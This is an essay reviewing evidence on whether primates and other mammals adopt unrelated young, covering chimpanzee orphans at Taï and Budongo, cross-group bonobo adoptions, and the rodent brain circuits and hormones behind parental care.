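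## Whether wild apes and monkeys adopt non-kin when relatives are available

Wild chimpanzees sometimes adopt orphans, even though chimpanzee mothers raise their infants largely alone. If shared child-rearing is what made humans willing to look after unrelated children, chimpanzees should seldom care for unrelated young. Experiments in captivity had seemed to support this prediction. In 2005 Joan Silk and her colleagues concluded that chimpanzees were indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members. Adoption also offers a good test of kin selection, because researchers can check whether an orphan's relatives adopt it before unrelated animals do.

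### Eighteen adoptions in the Taï forest

*Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (Boesch, Bolé and colleagues, 2010) describes 18 adoptions from 27 years of research on three communities in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire. The researchers counted a case as adoption if, for at least two months, the adopter stayed with the orphan constantly, waited for it during travel, defended it in conflicts and shared food with it. Adults at Taï don't normally wait for young that aren't their own, or respond when those young whimper at being left behind.

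Males made ten of the 18 adoptions. Only one was the orphan's father, and three were known or presumed older brothers. DNA tests indicated that another three were unrelated to the orphan, and the kinship of the remaining three was unknown. It is surprising that males adopt at all, because chimpanzee fathers do little for their own young beyond playing with and grooming them.

Victor, an infant chimpanzee at Taï, was two and a half when his mother died of anthrax in December 2008. Within days an unrelated male, Fredy, adopted him. For seven months, until Victor died, Fredy carried him on long journeys, slept in the same nest and cracked nuts for him. One day in February, Fredy opened 196 nuts in just over two hours and shared pieces of 79% of them. Another unrelated male, Porthos, looked after a young female, Gia, for 17 months, until he also died of anthrax. Taï chimpanzees walk about 8 km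 a day, and Porthos carried Gia on his back even during dangerous encounters with neighbouring communities.

Other males can also make adoption difficult. A middle-ranking male called Ulysse adopted two orphans, an unrelated male and probably his own younger sister, but gave both up after rivals harassed them. The alpha male, Brutus, also adopted two orphans, and they grew almost normally, although chimpanzees without a mother can fall up to six years behind in physical development.

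Orphans with a close relative in the group were no more likely to find an adopter than orphans without one (p = 0.463). Adoption also did not measurably improve an orphan's chance of living for two years after its mother's death (p = 0.54). Boesch and colleagues attribute the survival result to the high death rate at Taï, where eight of the 18 adoptions ended because the orphan died. They also had only about 36 orphans to compare, so they could have missed quite a large benefit.

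### Older siblings at Budongo

*‘Adoption’ by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees* (Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues, 2014) covers 21 years of records from a community in Budongo Forest, Uganda, where death rates are lower. In that time, 11 chimpanzees under 12 lost their mothers. They included three pairs of siblings. In each pair, the older one, aged nine to 11, immediately began caring for the younger one, aged four to six, and no adult helped. A four-year-old female with no maternal siblings went without consistent care for 11 months before an unrelated mother adopted her.

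Two of the other four orphans disappeared. The last two were a brother and sister, Pascal, who was ten, and Polina, who was four. Pascal didn't look after Polina. He had been travelling with the adult males for several years and had spent little time with her. Polina disappeared within two years.

Hobaiter and colleagues report that all seven adopted orphans survived, compared with one of the four others (p = 0.024). But three of those seven were the older siblings, who gave care rather than receiving it. Without them, four out of four adopted orphans survived, compared with one out of four others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 on the same test).

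They then added published cases from Taï and from two sites in Tanzania, Gombe and Mahale. The table shows who cared for each orphan and includes two cases in which the mother was only temporarily away.

| Site | Older sibling under 12 | Older sibling of 12 or over | Other relative | Non-kin adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budongo | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gombe | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mahale | no data | no data | no data | 4 |
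| Taï | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| All sites | 10 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

Non-kin adults adopted the orphan in 20 of the 36 cases (56%), but 13 of those 20 were at Taï. Siblings began caring for the orphan after about nine days on average, and non-siblings after about five months. In 16 cases the orphan had an older sibling in the group. No unrelated animal adopted any of these orphans, even though in 11 of the cases the only older sibling was itself immature. These communities have 40 to 100 members, so if adopters were random, non-kin would almost certainly have adopted some of the 16 orphans.

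Only the orphan's age predicted whether it survived another year. All the orphans aged six or over survived, compared with 42% of those under four. Adoption may therefore add little to a seven-year-old's chance of survival, though it may still help the orphan grow faster or suffer less.

### Why both findings can be right

Boesch and colleagues tested whether orphans with kin nearby are more likely to be adopted, whereas Hobaiter and colleagues looked at who the adopters were. Suppose ten orphans have an older sibling and ten don't, and five in each group are adopted, the first five by their siblings and the other five by non-kin. Having an older sibling then makes no difference to an orphan's chance of adoption, yet non-kin adopt only orphans without one.

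Hobaiter and colleagues also use "non-kin" for any animal with no known family tie to the orphan. Boesch and colleagues list the adopter's kinship as unknown in six of the 13 Taï cases counted as non-kin. In three more, the adopter was a female friend of the dead mother, and only three cases were classed as non-kin based on DNA tests. If all six adopters of unknown kinship were relatives, the share of non-kin adoptions across the four sites would fall from 56% to 39%.

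Even the DNA evidence does not show that the males and orphans were unrelated. They failed to match as father and child at two to four genetic markers, which rules out fatherhood, but a half-brother or an uncle could also fail to match at several markers.

Still, most pairs of chimpanzees in a community are unrelated, so these adopters were probably not all relatives. Taï probably has more adoption by non-kin than the other sites. Boesch and colleagues suggest that leopards are the reason. Taï has many of them, and its chimpanzees tend injured companions and join forces to defend one another. This danger may have made the chimpanzees responsive to others in need, and they may then have extended that response to orphans. At Budongo, by contrast, nobody had confirmed a sighting of a leopard or other large predator since research began there in the early 1990s.

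Hobaiter and colleagues point instead to how much time Taï chimpanzees spend together. An orphan there will already know many unrelated adults, and one of them may treat it much as a sibling would. The two explanations are compatible, since leopards may be part of the reason the chimpanzees stay close together.

Deaths could also explain the difference, even if chimpanzees at both sites behave the same way. Disease has killed many chimpanzees at Taï, so more orphans there have probably lost their older siblings as well as their mothers. A fair comparison would include only orphans with no maternal siblings, but Budongo had at most three of these, and two of them disappeared.

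Unrelated adults sometimes adopt orphans quickly. Fredy adopted Victor within days, and two of the dead mothers' friends adopted just as quickly. But Gia had been motherless for ten months when Porthos adopted her, and the unrelated orphan whom Ulysse adopted had been motherless for six.

### Infants from other groups

Adoption across groups is harder for kin selection to explain, because the adopter is less likely to be related to the infant. *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* (Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues, 2021) reports two such cases from Wamba in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

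Marie, who was about 18, already had two dependent daughters when she appeared in April 2019 with a third infant, Flora, aged about two and a half. She nursed Flora, shared food with her and carried her along with her own younger daughter. But she favoured her own young. Observers recorded her grooming one of the three 96 times, and only 13 of those involved Flora. Marie's older daughter whimpered and screamed when Marie refused to carry her.

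The other adopter, Chio, was in her fifties and probably past the age of having infants. Her only known daughter had left the group in 2013. In October 2019 she began carrying Ruby, a three-year-old from an unknown group. Both infants were still alive and in their adopters' care a year later.

Tokuyama and colleagues compared the females' mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring, with that of the infants. Neither infant shared a mitochondrial type with its adopter or any other female in its new group, so the adopters were not maternal relatives, though they could have been paternal ones. Researchers had seen Flora's mother near Marie's group on seven days in earlier years but never saw her interact with anyone in it, so a friendship between the mothers probably doesn't explain the adoption. Nobody knows how either infant became separated from its mother, or whether Flora's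 mother was dead.

A third case shows how such a separation can happen. In *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026) describe a meeting of two groups at Kokolopori, also in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in August 2024. Four females and a male from one group attacked a mother from the other, and 15 minutes later a six-year-old female from the attackers' group was carrying the mother's 52-day-old infant. Her adolescent brother then took the infant, held her upside down and dropped her. Their mother, Chapman, one of the attackers, eventually took the infant. Chapman carried her carefully and twice moved the infant's head towards her own nipples, but nobody saw the infant suckle. The infant died the next day, and Chapman carried the body for two more days. The researchers found no sign that Chapman and the infant's mother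 were related through the female line.

*Close encounters of the friendly kind* (Grueter and Pozzi, 2025) reviews the few other cases in primates. A female Angolan colobus monkey adopted an infant from outside her group while she had one of her own, which later died. A pair of titi monkeys took in a neighbour's infant, which the female nursed alongside her own and the male carried. A group of capuchins adopted a marmoset, a monkey of another genus. Grueter and Pozzi think kin selection is less likely to matter between groups than within them. They mention practice at mothering as a possible benefit, but researchers have mostly explained these cases as by-products of, for example, a strong attraction to infants or a failure to recognize one's own.

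*A Unique Case of Adoption in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests a direct benefit instead. These monkeys live in large troops made up of smaller units, each with one breeding male. A female in China who had given birth 15 days earlier was carrying and nursing a second infant, which came from another unit, and she looked after it for seven months. DNA tests showed that the adopted infant was unrelated to her but that its father was the male of her own unit, whereas a bachelor male had fathered her own infant. Males of this species sometimes kill infants that aren't theirs. Zhao and colleagues propose that she adopted the male's offspring to make him more tolerant of hers.

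For this to be her strategy, she would have to respond to who had fathered each infant. But a female who has just given birth may also accept another newborn whoever its father is, and we can't tell from a single case which explanation is right.

### Gorillas and macaques

Morrison, Eckardt and colleagues (2021), in *Social groups buffer maternal loss in mountain gorillas*, studied 59 gorillas in Rwanda that had lost their mothers between the ages of two and eight. In the six months after the loss, the orphans spent more time near other group members, and their relationship with the dominant male strengthened most, whether or not he was their father. But other adult males and adolescent females had more contact with their own orphaned younger siblings than with other orphans. The data don't show whether the orphans or the older gorillas sought the contact.

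Morrison and colleagues found no clear effect of losing a mother on survival, but their estimates are imprecise. For females orphaned between the ages of two and four, the estimated risk of death was about twice that of females who kept their mothers, but the plausible range runs from a third lower to more than six times as high.

A dominant male gorilla has little need to tell his own infants from those of other males. Morrison, Eckardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Social adversity in early life has minimal, predominantly positive long-term consequences* that the male who was dominant in a gorilla's first year was its father in 70.4% of the 115 cases they could check. If he were unrelated to the other infants, his average relatedness to the group's infants would be about 0.35. Kin selection would then favour helping any infant in the group if the help raised the infant's reproductive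 success by about three times as much as it lowered his own.

Female macaques usually stay in the group where they were born, so a female who adopts within her group has a fair chance of being related to the infant, and researchers need to know the family tree to tell whether she is. In *Successful adoption of non-orphaned infant by a parous, nursing female in yaki*, Graham, Holden and colleagues (2024) mention two recent cases in which the relationship was known. In a Taihangshan macaque group in northern China, an older sister adopted her orphaned sibling with help from the orphan's father. In the other case, a three-week-old Tibetan macaque was adopted by a granddaughter of its mother.

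Graham and colleagues report a case of their own from crested macaques in Indonesia. Fiona, who had a three-week-old infant, took on a two-week-old whose mother, Kristi, was healthy and living in the same group. Kristi made no visible attempt to get the infant back and gave birth again eight months later, almost a year before Fiona did. Fiona's care may therefore have delayed her own next infant and hastened Kristi's, but nobody knows whether the two females were related.

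Kinship is also unknown for the five orphaned bonnet macaques that Anand and colleagues followed in India. The one survivor had the most carers, including the alpha male, who helped no other orphan. Anand and colleagues think he was probably related to the survivor, but they had no DNA to test this. They conclude that having more carers kept orphans alive longer. But an infant that lives longer also has more time to gain carers, and five infants are too few to separate the two effects.

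### Which adoptions researchers hear about

Researchers are more likely to publish a report of an adult adopting an infant from another group than one of a young chimpanzee carrying its little brother, so published cases probably overstate how often adopters are unrelated. Gaps in paternity data add to this overstatement because they hide relatives on the father's side. Long-term records of every orphan in a community, such as those from Taï and Budongo, largely avoid the bias towards unusual cases, but they still have gaps in paternity data.

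Failed adoptions are easy to miss. Graham and colleagues mention two unpublished failed attempts at adoption between groups of crested macaques, in 2010 and 2016, that other researchers had told them about. At Kokolopori, an observer who arrived three days late would have found one infant missing and no sign that anyone had tried to care for her. The figures from Taï leave out 22 unweaned infants who disappeared with their mothers and a few others who died within a couple of weeks.

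Delays in adoption also distort comparisons of survival. Gia lived for ten months without a mother before Porthos adopted her. If she had died in the fifth month, she would have counted as an orphan without an adopter. Late adoptions therefore go only to orphans who have already survived for a while without a mother, which makes adoption look more effective than it is. Researchers could correct for this by comparing each adopted orphan with others of the same age who had been without a mother for just as long.

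### What each explanation predicts

Kin selection predicts that relatives will adopt first, and among chimpanzees older siblings do. However, Hobaiter and colleagues found no case of a chimpanzee adopting a sibling who shared only its father, although such siblings are as closely related as those who share only a mother. This makes sense if chimpanzees identify kin by having grown up with them, since offspring of the same father usually grow up apart. Pascal's failure to help Polina is also consistent with this explanation. Such a cue could also lead an adult to adopt an unrelated orphan it knows well, but kin selection does not predict years of care for an orphan the adopter barely knew.

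If adoption is misdirected parental care, a needy infant should trigger that care in whoever is nearby. Fiona and the snub-nosed monkey, who both had newborns, fit this prediction well, and Chapman may too. Chimpanzees fit it less well, because the female at Budongo spent 11 months among adults before one of them adopted her. An orphan's need alone evidently isn't enough to prompt adoption in that species.

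Benefits to the carer explain these adoptions rather poorly. Males who care for a dead female's infant can't be doing it to court her. Marie, Chio and Fiona had all raised infants before, so they had little need for practice, although practice could explain why adolescent females carried several of the bonnet macaque orphans. If chimpanzees adopted to gain allies, they should prefer males, because females usually leave the community when they mature. But 11 of the 20 orphans in the non-kin cases were female. Female bonobos do form alliances, sometimes across groups, so Flora and Ruby could still become useful allies to their adopters. Boesch and colleagues suggest that adopting might improve a male's reputation, but had not shown that adopters father more young.

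The shared child-rearing view predicts that apes whose mothers get little help will seldom care for unrelated young. Fredy and Porthos show that such apes can do so for many months, so this care can't require a history of shared child-rearing. That history might still have made humans quicker to care for unrelated children and less dependent on already knowing them. Marmosets and tamarins, which also share infant care, would be a useful test. If the view is right, a group that comes across an unrelated orphan should take it in within days, rather than after the five months that non-sibling chimpanzees needed on average.

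## What triggers care, and whether kinship is among the triggers

Animals can't perceive relatedness directly, so their care must depend on things they can hear, smell, see or feel in their own bodies. An infant's signals are evidently not enough by themselves, since some chimpanzee orphans waited months to be adopted. Researchers have worked out most of the mechanism in mice, because they can switch chosen groups of mouse brain cells on and off.

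### Cries, smells and round faces

When a mouse pup strays from the nest, a parent carries it back in its mouth. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* attributes this to the pup's ultrasonic calls and chemical signals. But virgin male mice often attack pups. Virgin female rodents typically avoid pups at first, according to *Novel aspect of oxytocin neurons mediating parental behavior and aversive burying behavior*, and will build a new nest elsewhere if they find pups beside their own. Virgin female laboratory mice, however, usually retrieve pups.

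In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that adults also respond to an infant's looks. His "baby schema" is a set of features that includes a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks. He thought it worked across species, which would explain why people find puppies appealing.

The evidence from other primates is thin. In 2019, Yuri Kawaguchi and colleagues found that chimpanzees paid more attention to infants of their own species than to adults, but bonobos did not. Grueter, Roncin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterospecific social behavior in primates* that nobody has systematically checked whether the schema works in other species.

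### The carer's bodily state

Whether a pup's cry leads to care or attack depends largely on the adult. Around the time of birth, a female mammal's levels of prolactin, which drives milk production, and oxytocin, which releases the milk, rise. Both hormones also act on the brain. Katerina Petrova (2026) notes in the Russian news report *Две макаки усыновили подросших детенышей* that macaques who adopt are usually females who are pregnant or have recently given birth, including some who have just lost an infant. The orphans they adopt are usually less than a month old.

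That pattern doesn't prove that hormones cause adoption, since a female who has lost an infant differs from others in many ways. An experiment on emperor penguins provides better evidence. In 2006, Frédéric Angelier and colleagues gave a drug that lowers prolactin to penguins that had lost their egg or chick. The treated birds kidnapped fewer chicks than untreated birds that had also failed to breed. The chicks were strangers in both groups, so the hormone affected how much the birds wanted a chick, whoever its parents were.

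Oxytocin has similar effects in rodents. Virgin female mice begin to retrieve pups after researchers deliver oxytocin to their brains, or after living for a while with a mother and her litter. In *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking*, researchers stimulated oxytocin fibres that run to the front of the brain in virgin mandarin voles. Males that already cared for pups approached and retrieved them more readily, while caring females behaved as before. Voles of both sexes that usually attacked pups took longer to do so. The groups were very small, so the difference between the sexes may not be reliable.

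Mating also changes how male mice treat pups. A male that has mated and then lived with the female will retrieve pups. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that expectant fathers attack pups less as the birth approaches.

This timing lets kinship influence care without the male having to recognize any pup. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so the pups a male meets three weeks after mating, in the nest of the female he lives with, are probably his. A male who becomes gentle on that schedule will mostly spare his own offspring, but he will also spare a stranger's pup if an experimenter gives him one.

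### Switching care on in mice

The medial preoptic area is a small region near the base of the brain, at the front of the hypothalamus. Jamieson and Kohl describe it as the hub of the brain's care network. When researchers damaged it in female rats, they stopped retrieving and grooming pups and building nests, though the rats could still move and sense their surroundings more or less normally.

Such damage destroys many types of cell at once. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues at Harvard looked for the type that mattered for care, and found that many of the cells active after mice had cared for pups made galanin, a small signalling molecule. They then tested these cells in two ways, which *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* summarises.

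Researchers killed the galanin cells, which severely impaired care in both sexes. Virgin females, which would normally have looked after pups, attacked them instead. *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour* adds that sexually experienced mice without these cells did not start attacking pups. The researchers then made the cells light-sensitive in virgin males and switched them on through an optical fibre. The males stopped attacking pups and groomed them more.

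The second test is more important for understanding care of unrelated young. The males were virgins, so none of the pups could have been theirs. They had not lived with a pregnant female or gone through any of the changes that normally make a father gentle. Activating one type of cell was enough to stop them from attacking pups they would otherwise have bitten.

The galanin cells control only part of parenting. Stimulating them affects grooming, retrieval and attack, but not other parental acts such as crouching over the pups, which seems to depend on cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus.

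### Cells that work against care

Other cells push the animal towards neglect or attack. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* reports that when researchers used light to activate one such group in virgin females, the mice retrieved fewer pups, took longer to do it and spent less time with them in the nest. The researchers had to begin every test with the light on, because a female who had once cared for pups kept doing so even when these cells were activated.

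*Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) found that hunger could also lead virgin female mice to attack pups. The cells that drive hunger send fibres to the medial preoptic area and appear to reduce its activity. This area was one of five, out of 53 brain areas checked, that were less active in the attackers than in the other females. A female's hormonal state affected how likely hunger was to make her attack. This response to hunger makes evolutionary sense, since a starving female has little energy to spare for any pup.

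The newest work shows how motherhood acts on the circuit. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, published in December 2025 by Dulac's laboratory, concerns a group of cells near the galanin cells that are normally active only in lactating mice. Activating them with a drug made virgin females more parental, and it activated the galanin cells even when no pups were present. In mothers, 48% of galanin cells showed signs of recent activity after the drug, compared with 8% after salt water. The share also rose clearly in virgins, so the connection exists before a female gives birth. Hormones may therefore switch on an existing circuit, which would help explain why females without young of their own can become carers.

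None of these experiments has found cells that respond to relatedness. A ewe recognizes her own lamb by smell, and that information must reach the circuit somehow. But the smell is only a cue to kinship, so a shepherd can get her to accept an orphan by dressing it in her dead lamb's skin.

### How much of this applies to primates

Jamieson and Kohl report that damage to the medial preoptic area also disrupts care in marmosets and sheep. Kazutaka Shinozuka and colleagues, who published the marmoset finding in 2022, studied alloparents in captive families. Older siblings with damage to one part of the medial preoptic area carried infants less and tolerated them less, but their general health and other social behaviour seemed unaffected.

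The same brain region matters for care in at least one monkey species. But nobody has switched on galanin cells in an ape or a person, and brain scans of human parents can show which areas are active but not whether those areas cause the care. It is reasonable to expect that humans have a version of this circuit, but we don't know how much it controls, because humans and other apes can also act on memories and relationships, and humans can act on rules as well.

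Primates also seem to depend less on the hormones of birth to trigger care. *Infant Handling Among Primates* (Dunayer and Berman, 2018) reports that primates, particularly females, tend to be attracted to other mothers' infants and often want to touch and hold them. Many of these females are neither pregnant nor nursing, and male chimpanzees adopt orphans.

### Two macaques who began to lactate

A 2026 paper in *Primates* by Masayuki Nakamichi and colleagues describes two female Japanese macaques who adopted and nursed infants although neither had a young infant of her own. These cases suggest that adoption does not require the hormones of birth. Petrova gives the details.

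In September 2006, four adult females disappeared from a group at Katsuyama in Japan, leaving three infants aged four to five months. The only female orphan vanished within three weeks and probably died. Over the following month, an adult female occasionally held, carried and groomed one of the two male orphans. Observers first saw her nurse him 37 days after his mother disappeared, and she also defended him against a high-ranking male. Two months later, observers confirmed that she had milk. She nursed him until she gave birth, when he was between 13 and 15 months old.

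The other male went without regular care for seven months, though he was sometimes near his older sister. Then observers saw him riding on an adult female's back. She groomed him that day, and two days later she was nursing him. He was about a year old, when most young macaques need far less from their mothers. He suckled until he was 23 months old and rode on her back for longer than macaque mothers usually allow.

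Both adopters had raised several infants before, but neither was nursing or pregnant at the time. Macaque pregnancies last a little under six months, and the first female began nursing at least seven months before she gave birth, the second about a year before. In both cases the milk came after contact with the infant, probably because suckling stimulates prolactin. Women who adopt can sometimes produce milk in the same way.

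Earlier births may still have prepared these two females to give care, but a dolphin's adoption of a dead mother's newborn suggests that previous birth isn't essential. According to *A wild Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin adopts a socially and genetically distant neonate*, the adoptive mother had probably never had a calf, yet she nursed the orphan and stayed with it for 102 days.

The macaques also show that need alone predicts care poorly. The three orphans were nearly the same age and lost their mothers in the same month, but one was adopted within weeks, one was adopted the following spring, and one was never adopted. Nakamichi and colleagues think the two males were distressed at losing mothers they were already attached to, which slowed the new relationships but later made them strong. That is plausible, but two cases are too few to test it.

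### Infants of other species

Care evolved to help kin, but its triggers are imprecise enough that some mammals adopt even infants of another species.

The best-documented case in wild primates is a marmoset that capuchins adopted in Brazil. Izar, Verderane and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-Genus Adoption of a Marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) by Wild Capuchin Monkeys*, report that the marmoset was at most two months old in March 2004, when observers first saw it clinging to an adult female capuchin. By July a second female had taken over its care, and it stayed with the capuchins for 14 months. An adult marmoset weighs about 400 grams and an adult capuchin three or four kilograms, and the young capuchins used less force when they played with the marmoset.

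In January 2005, the researchers compared the marmoset with a capuchin of about the same age. The marmoset clung to a carrier in 6% of the observations and the young capuchin in 3%, but the two received similar amounts of maternal care overall. The second adopter fetched the marmoset when it fell behind and called insistently, or when other capuchins gave alarm calls. Observers also saw it in a nursing position with her, although her youngest living offspring was about three and she probably had no milk.

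Izar and colleagues suggest that several things made this possible. Capuchins are attracted to infants and tolerate them taking scraps of food. The marmoset could cling without help, as a baby capuchin does, and was light to carry. People also left food for the group, so the monkeys lost little by sharing. But the marmoset couldn't leap as far as the capuchins, and once seems to have been left alone for five hours. Sometimes it called for many minutes while the capuchins went on cracking nuts. It disappeared when it was almost adult.

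Grueter and Pozzi also mention a bottlenose dolphin in French Polynesia that adopted a melon-headed whale calf. Pamela Carzon and colleagues followed the pair. The adoption is more surprising because the dolphin already had a young calf of her own, and dolphins normally raise one at a time. She nursed the whale calf, and it stayed with her for about three years.

### Care, play and rough handling

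Most contact between species is much briefer. Grueter and colleagues collected 427 cases of primates interacting socially with other species, from published research, online media and a survey of researchers. The cases involved 88 primate species and 127 partner species, 55 of them not primates. Play and grooming accounted for 275 of the cases.

Twenty-six of these were abusive and a few were sexual, although news coverage has tended to describe them all as friendly. At least 13 animals died of violent handling, including seven birds, two pangolins and a cat. The total is also a poor measure of how common such contact is. The primatologist Cédric Sueur warns that the numbers reflect where people were watching (Kranking, 2026, *Do Monkeys Keep Pets?*).

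The survey included a test of whether infant features, known as the baby schema, trigger friendly behaviour. Adult primates did not direct more of this behaviour at the young of other species than at adults. Of 81 friendly contacts in which the partner's age was known, 44 were with adults and 37 with young. Adult females chose adults in 25 of 34 cases.

This is weaker evidence against the schema than it looks. The test assumes that primates meet as many young animals as adults. If only a third of the animals they met were young, we would expect 27 of the 81 contacts to be with young, and the actual 37 would suggest a preference for them. Females would still show no preference for young, since nine out of 34 is slightly below a third. But members of a single group in Costa Rica did most of the capuchins' grooming of other species, so some of the 25 cases may reflect that group's habit. More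 importantly, grooming an adult spider monkey isn't parental care. A fair test would count only carrying, feeding, nursing and protection, and record which young animals were within reach.

Carrying an infant is also not always a sign of care. On the Panamanian island of Jicarón, young male capuchins carried off infant howler monkeys. Popular Science's *Capuchin monkeys kidnap baby howler monkeys, shocking scientists* reports that at least four of the infants died, and the rest probably did too, because they had no milk and the capuchins stopped them escaping. In a 1970 case, three spider monkeys took turns with a howler infant and pulled at its limbs to get it from one another. One rested on top of it for half an hour while it cried.

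In Defector's article *Can a monkey have a pet*, Grueter says that he sees a continuum from care to harm, and that observers have to judge by behaviour because they can't be certain of intent. The most useful sign is probably how the adult responds to the infant's distress. The capuchin who went back for the calling marmoset was caring for it. The spider monkey who sat on a crying howler was attracted to infants, but the attraction did not lead to care. An infant's appeal may therefore draw an animal closer, while its cries separately guide what the animal does next.

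### How people respond to babies and vulnerable strangers

Experiments on people support Lorenz's idea better than the animal evidence does. In 2009, Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to make their faces rounder, with higher foreheads and bigger eyes, or the reverse. The 122 students who saw the photographs rated the more infantile faces as cuter and said they felt more motivated to care for those babies. All the babies were strangers, so family resemblance can't explain the result. But saying you want to care for a baby takes no effort, and the study did not measure actual care.

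The caring response extends beyond babies. In 2005, the American psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested the common assumption that people feel most for those who resemble them. They asked students how they felt about a fellow student, a child, a grown dog or a puppy, each with the same kind of need. The students reported more empathic concern (a warm, sympathetic feeling for someone in need) for the child and both dogs than for the fellow student, who was much more like them. Batson suggested that this concern comes from the impulse to nurture the young.

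The grown dog wasn't an infant, so people may respond to dependence as much as to youth. But dogs also have rather infantile faces, and David Lishner and colleagues found in 2008 that people felt more concern for adults in need who had infant-like features, which suggests that looks matter too. These studies mostly relied on what students said they felt, and students may think they ought to feel more for a child than for a classmate.

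### Preston's argument that altruism began with retrieval

The American psychologist Stephanie Preston has tried to connect the human findings to the rodent circuit, first in a 2013 article, *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care*, and later in a book, *The Altruistic Urge* (2022). She starts from the mother rat's strong drive to retrieve pups. In an experiment from the 1960s, mother rats earned pups by pressing a lever and carried each one to the nest. They continued for hours, collecting far more pups than any litter contains.

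Preston argues that mammals share the brain circuit that makes rats retrieve pups, and that it also produces the human urge to rush to someone's aid. If so, someone who pulls a stranger's child out of a pond is doing something very like what the rat does. If the two behaviours have a common evolutionary origin, they should also depend on the same brain areas and hormones.

It also predicts that the urge to help will be strongest when the victim is helpless, visibly distressed and in immediate danger, and when the observer knows what to do and can do it. A person who can't swim may stand frozen beside the pond, just as a virgin rat may back away from a pup. A distant famine should also move people less than one crying child, even though the famine kills many people.

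Preston's account is a more specific version of the misdirected care explanation, and its predictions about ability are useful because simple accounts of empathy don't make them. But other theories would also predict several of its conditions, since anyone deciding whether to help would consider how urgent the need is and whether they could do any good. To support Preston's account in particular, researchers would need to show that something known to affect parental care, such as a hormone, also changes how readily people rescue strangers.

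Critics also doubt how much of human kindness Preston's account can explain. The psychologist Michael McCullough argues in *The Kindness of Strangers* (2020) that people's concern for distant strangers owes more to reciprocity, the pursuit of a good reputation and the ability to reason. Giving to a famine appeal takes planning, and the donor doesn't hear anyone cry, so the account fits emergencies much better than organised charity.

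Orphans such as Gia the chimpanzee and the second male macaque at Katsuyama are another difficulty for Preston's account, since its conditions seem to have been met for months before any adult adopted them. Their need may have been less obvious than a newborn's, since both could walk and partly feed themselves. The account also allows for adults avoiding an infant, which familiarity with the infant can reduce.

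## How experience and familiarity decide which young receive care

Virgin female rats usually avoid pups at first, but most begin to care for them after about a week together. In sheep, experience instead narrows care. A ewe that has just given birth takes an interest in any newborn lamb, but within about two hours she accepts only the one she has been licking.

### Rats that get used to pups

In 1967 the American psychologist Jay Rosenblatt reported that virgin rats start to behave like mothers if they live with pups for long enough. In these experiments, researchers leave pups with the rat day and night and replace them with fresh ones every day. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* reports that rats usually take six to eight days to start, with a range of two to eleven. Females without ovaries also begin to care for pups, so the change doesn't depend on ovarian hormones.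 Because the pups are replaced daily, a rat that starts on the seventh day has known those pups for a few hours at most, so she has got used to pups in general.

Age and sex affect how long rats must spend with pups before they care for them. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* gives one day for 20-day-old females and seven for adult males. It suggests that rats avoid pups at first because an animal that isn't a mother can't be sure the pups are its relatives. If so, a week of contact may serve as a rough kinship cue, since a wild rat that meets pups every day probably shares a nest with them. But the rat may start caring for the pups simply because it no longer fears them as something strange.

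Results also differ between laboratories. Herrenkohl and Lisk (1973), in *The effects of sensitization and social isolation on maternal behavior*, found that 33 of 67 virgins retrieved pups when they first met them. In the ventral tegmental study, virgins that had lived with a mother and her litter since the birth still retrieved no pups eight or nine days later. Perhaps the mother's care left nothing for them to do, or the pups had grown too old to prompt care.

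Exposure can also endanger the pups. Virgin rats often kill newborns, and in *Neuronal Properties in the Lateral Habenula and Adult–Newborn Interactions*, six of eight virgin male mice attacked the pup they met.

### Mice that learn from mothers

Virgin female laboratory mice are more willing than rats to care for pups, and they too improve with practice. *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice* reports that they took an average of 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups on the first day and 73 seconds on the third. Biological mothers took 67 seconds on the first day and foster mothers took 57, so mouse mothers don't seem to become as choosy as ewes about which young they care for.

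Living with a mother speeds up the learning. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, filmed virgins around the clock in cages with an experienced mother and her litter. These virgins began to retrieve pups reliably on the second day, earlier than virgins that lived with pups but no mother. When a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased her back. Mothers did this hundreds of times, but rarely when there were no pups. The more a mother chased a virgin back to the nest on the first day, the more pups the virgin retrieved at the end of that day.

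Herding brings the virgin into contact with pups, so it doesn't show whether she also learns by watching. To find out, the researchers had mothers retrieve ten pups a day for four days in front of virgins that lived apart from the mothers and pups. They tested each virgin about half an hour after each session and counted her as having learned if she retrieved at least one pup over the four days.

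| What separated the virgin from the mother | Virgins that learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 15 |
| Transparent barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Transparent barrier, virgin without oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |

All the virgins met pups during their own tests, so the difference between the two kinds of barrier is good evidence that they learned by sight. The result for oxytocin receptors is less clear, because the gap between 3 of 10 and 12 of 19 could be due to chance (p = 0.13 on Fisher's exact test). A further experiment provides better evidence. When the researchers blocked oxytocin in the left auditory cortex, which helps mice respond to pups' distress calls, only 2 of 10 virgins learned, compared with 7 of 9 given salt water instead.

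Silencing the brain's oxytocin neurons delayed the start of pup retrieval in virgins but had little effect on those already retrieving. Oxytocin therefore seems to matter more for learning to retrieve pups than for continuing to do it.

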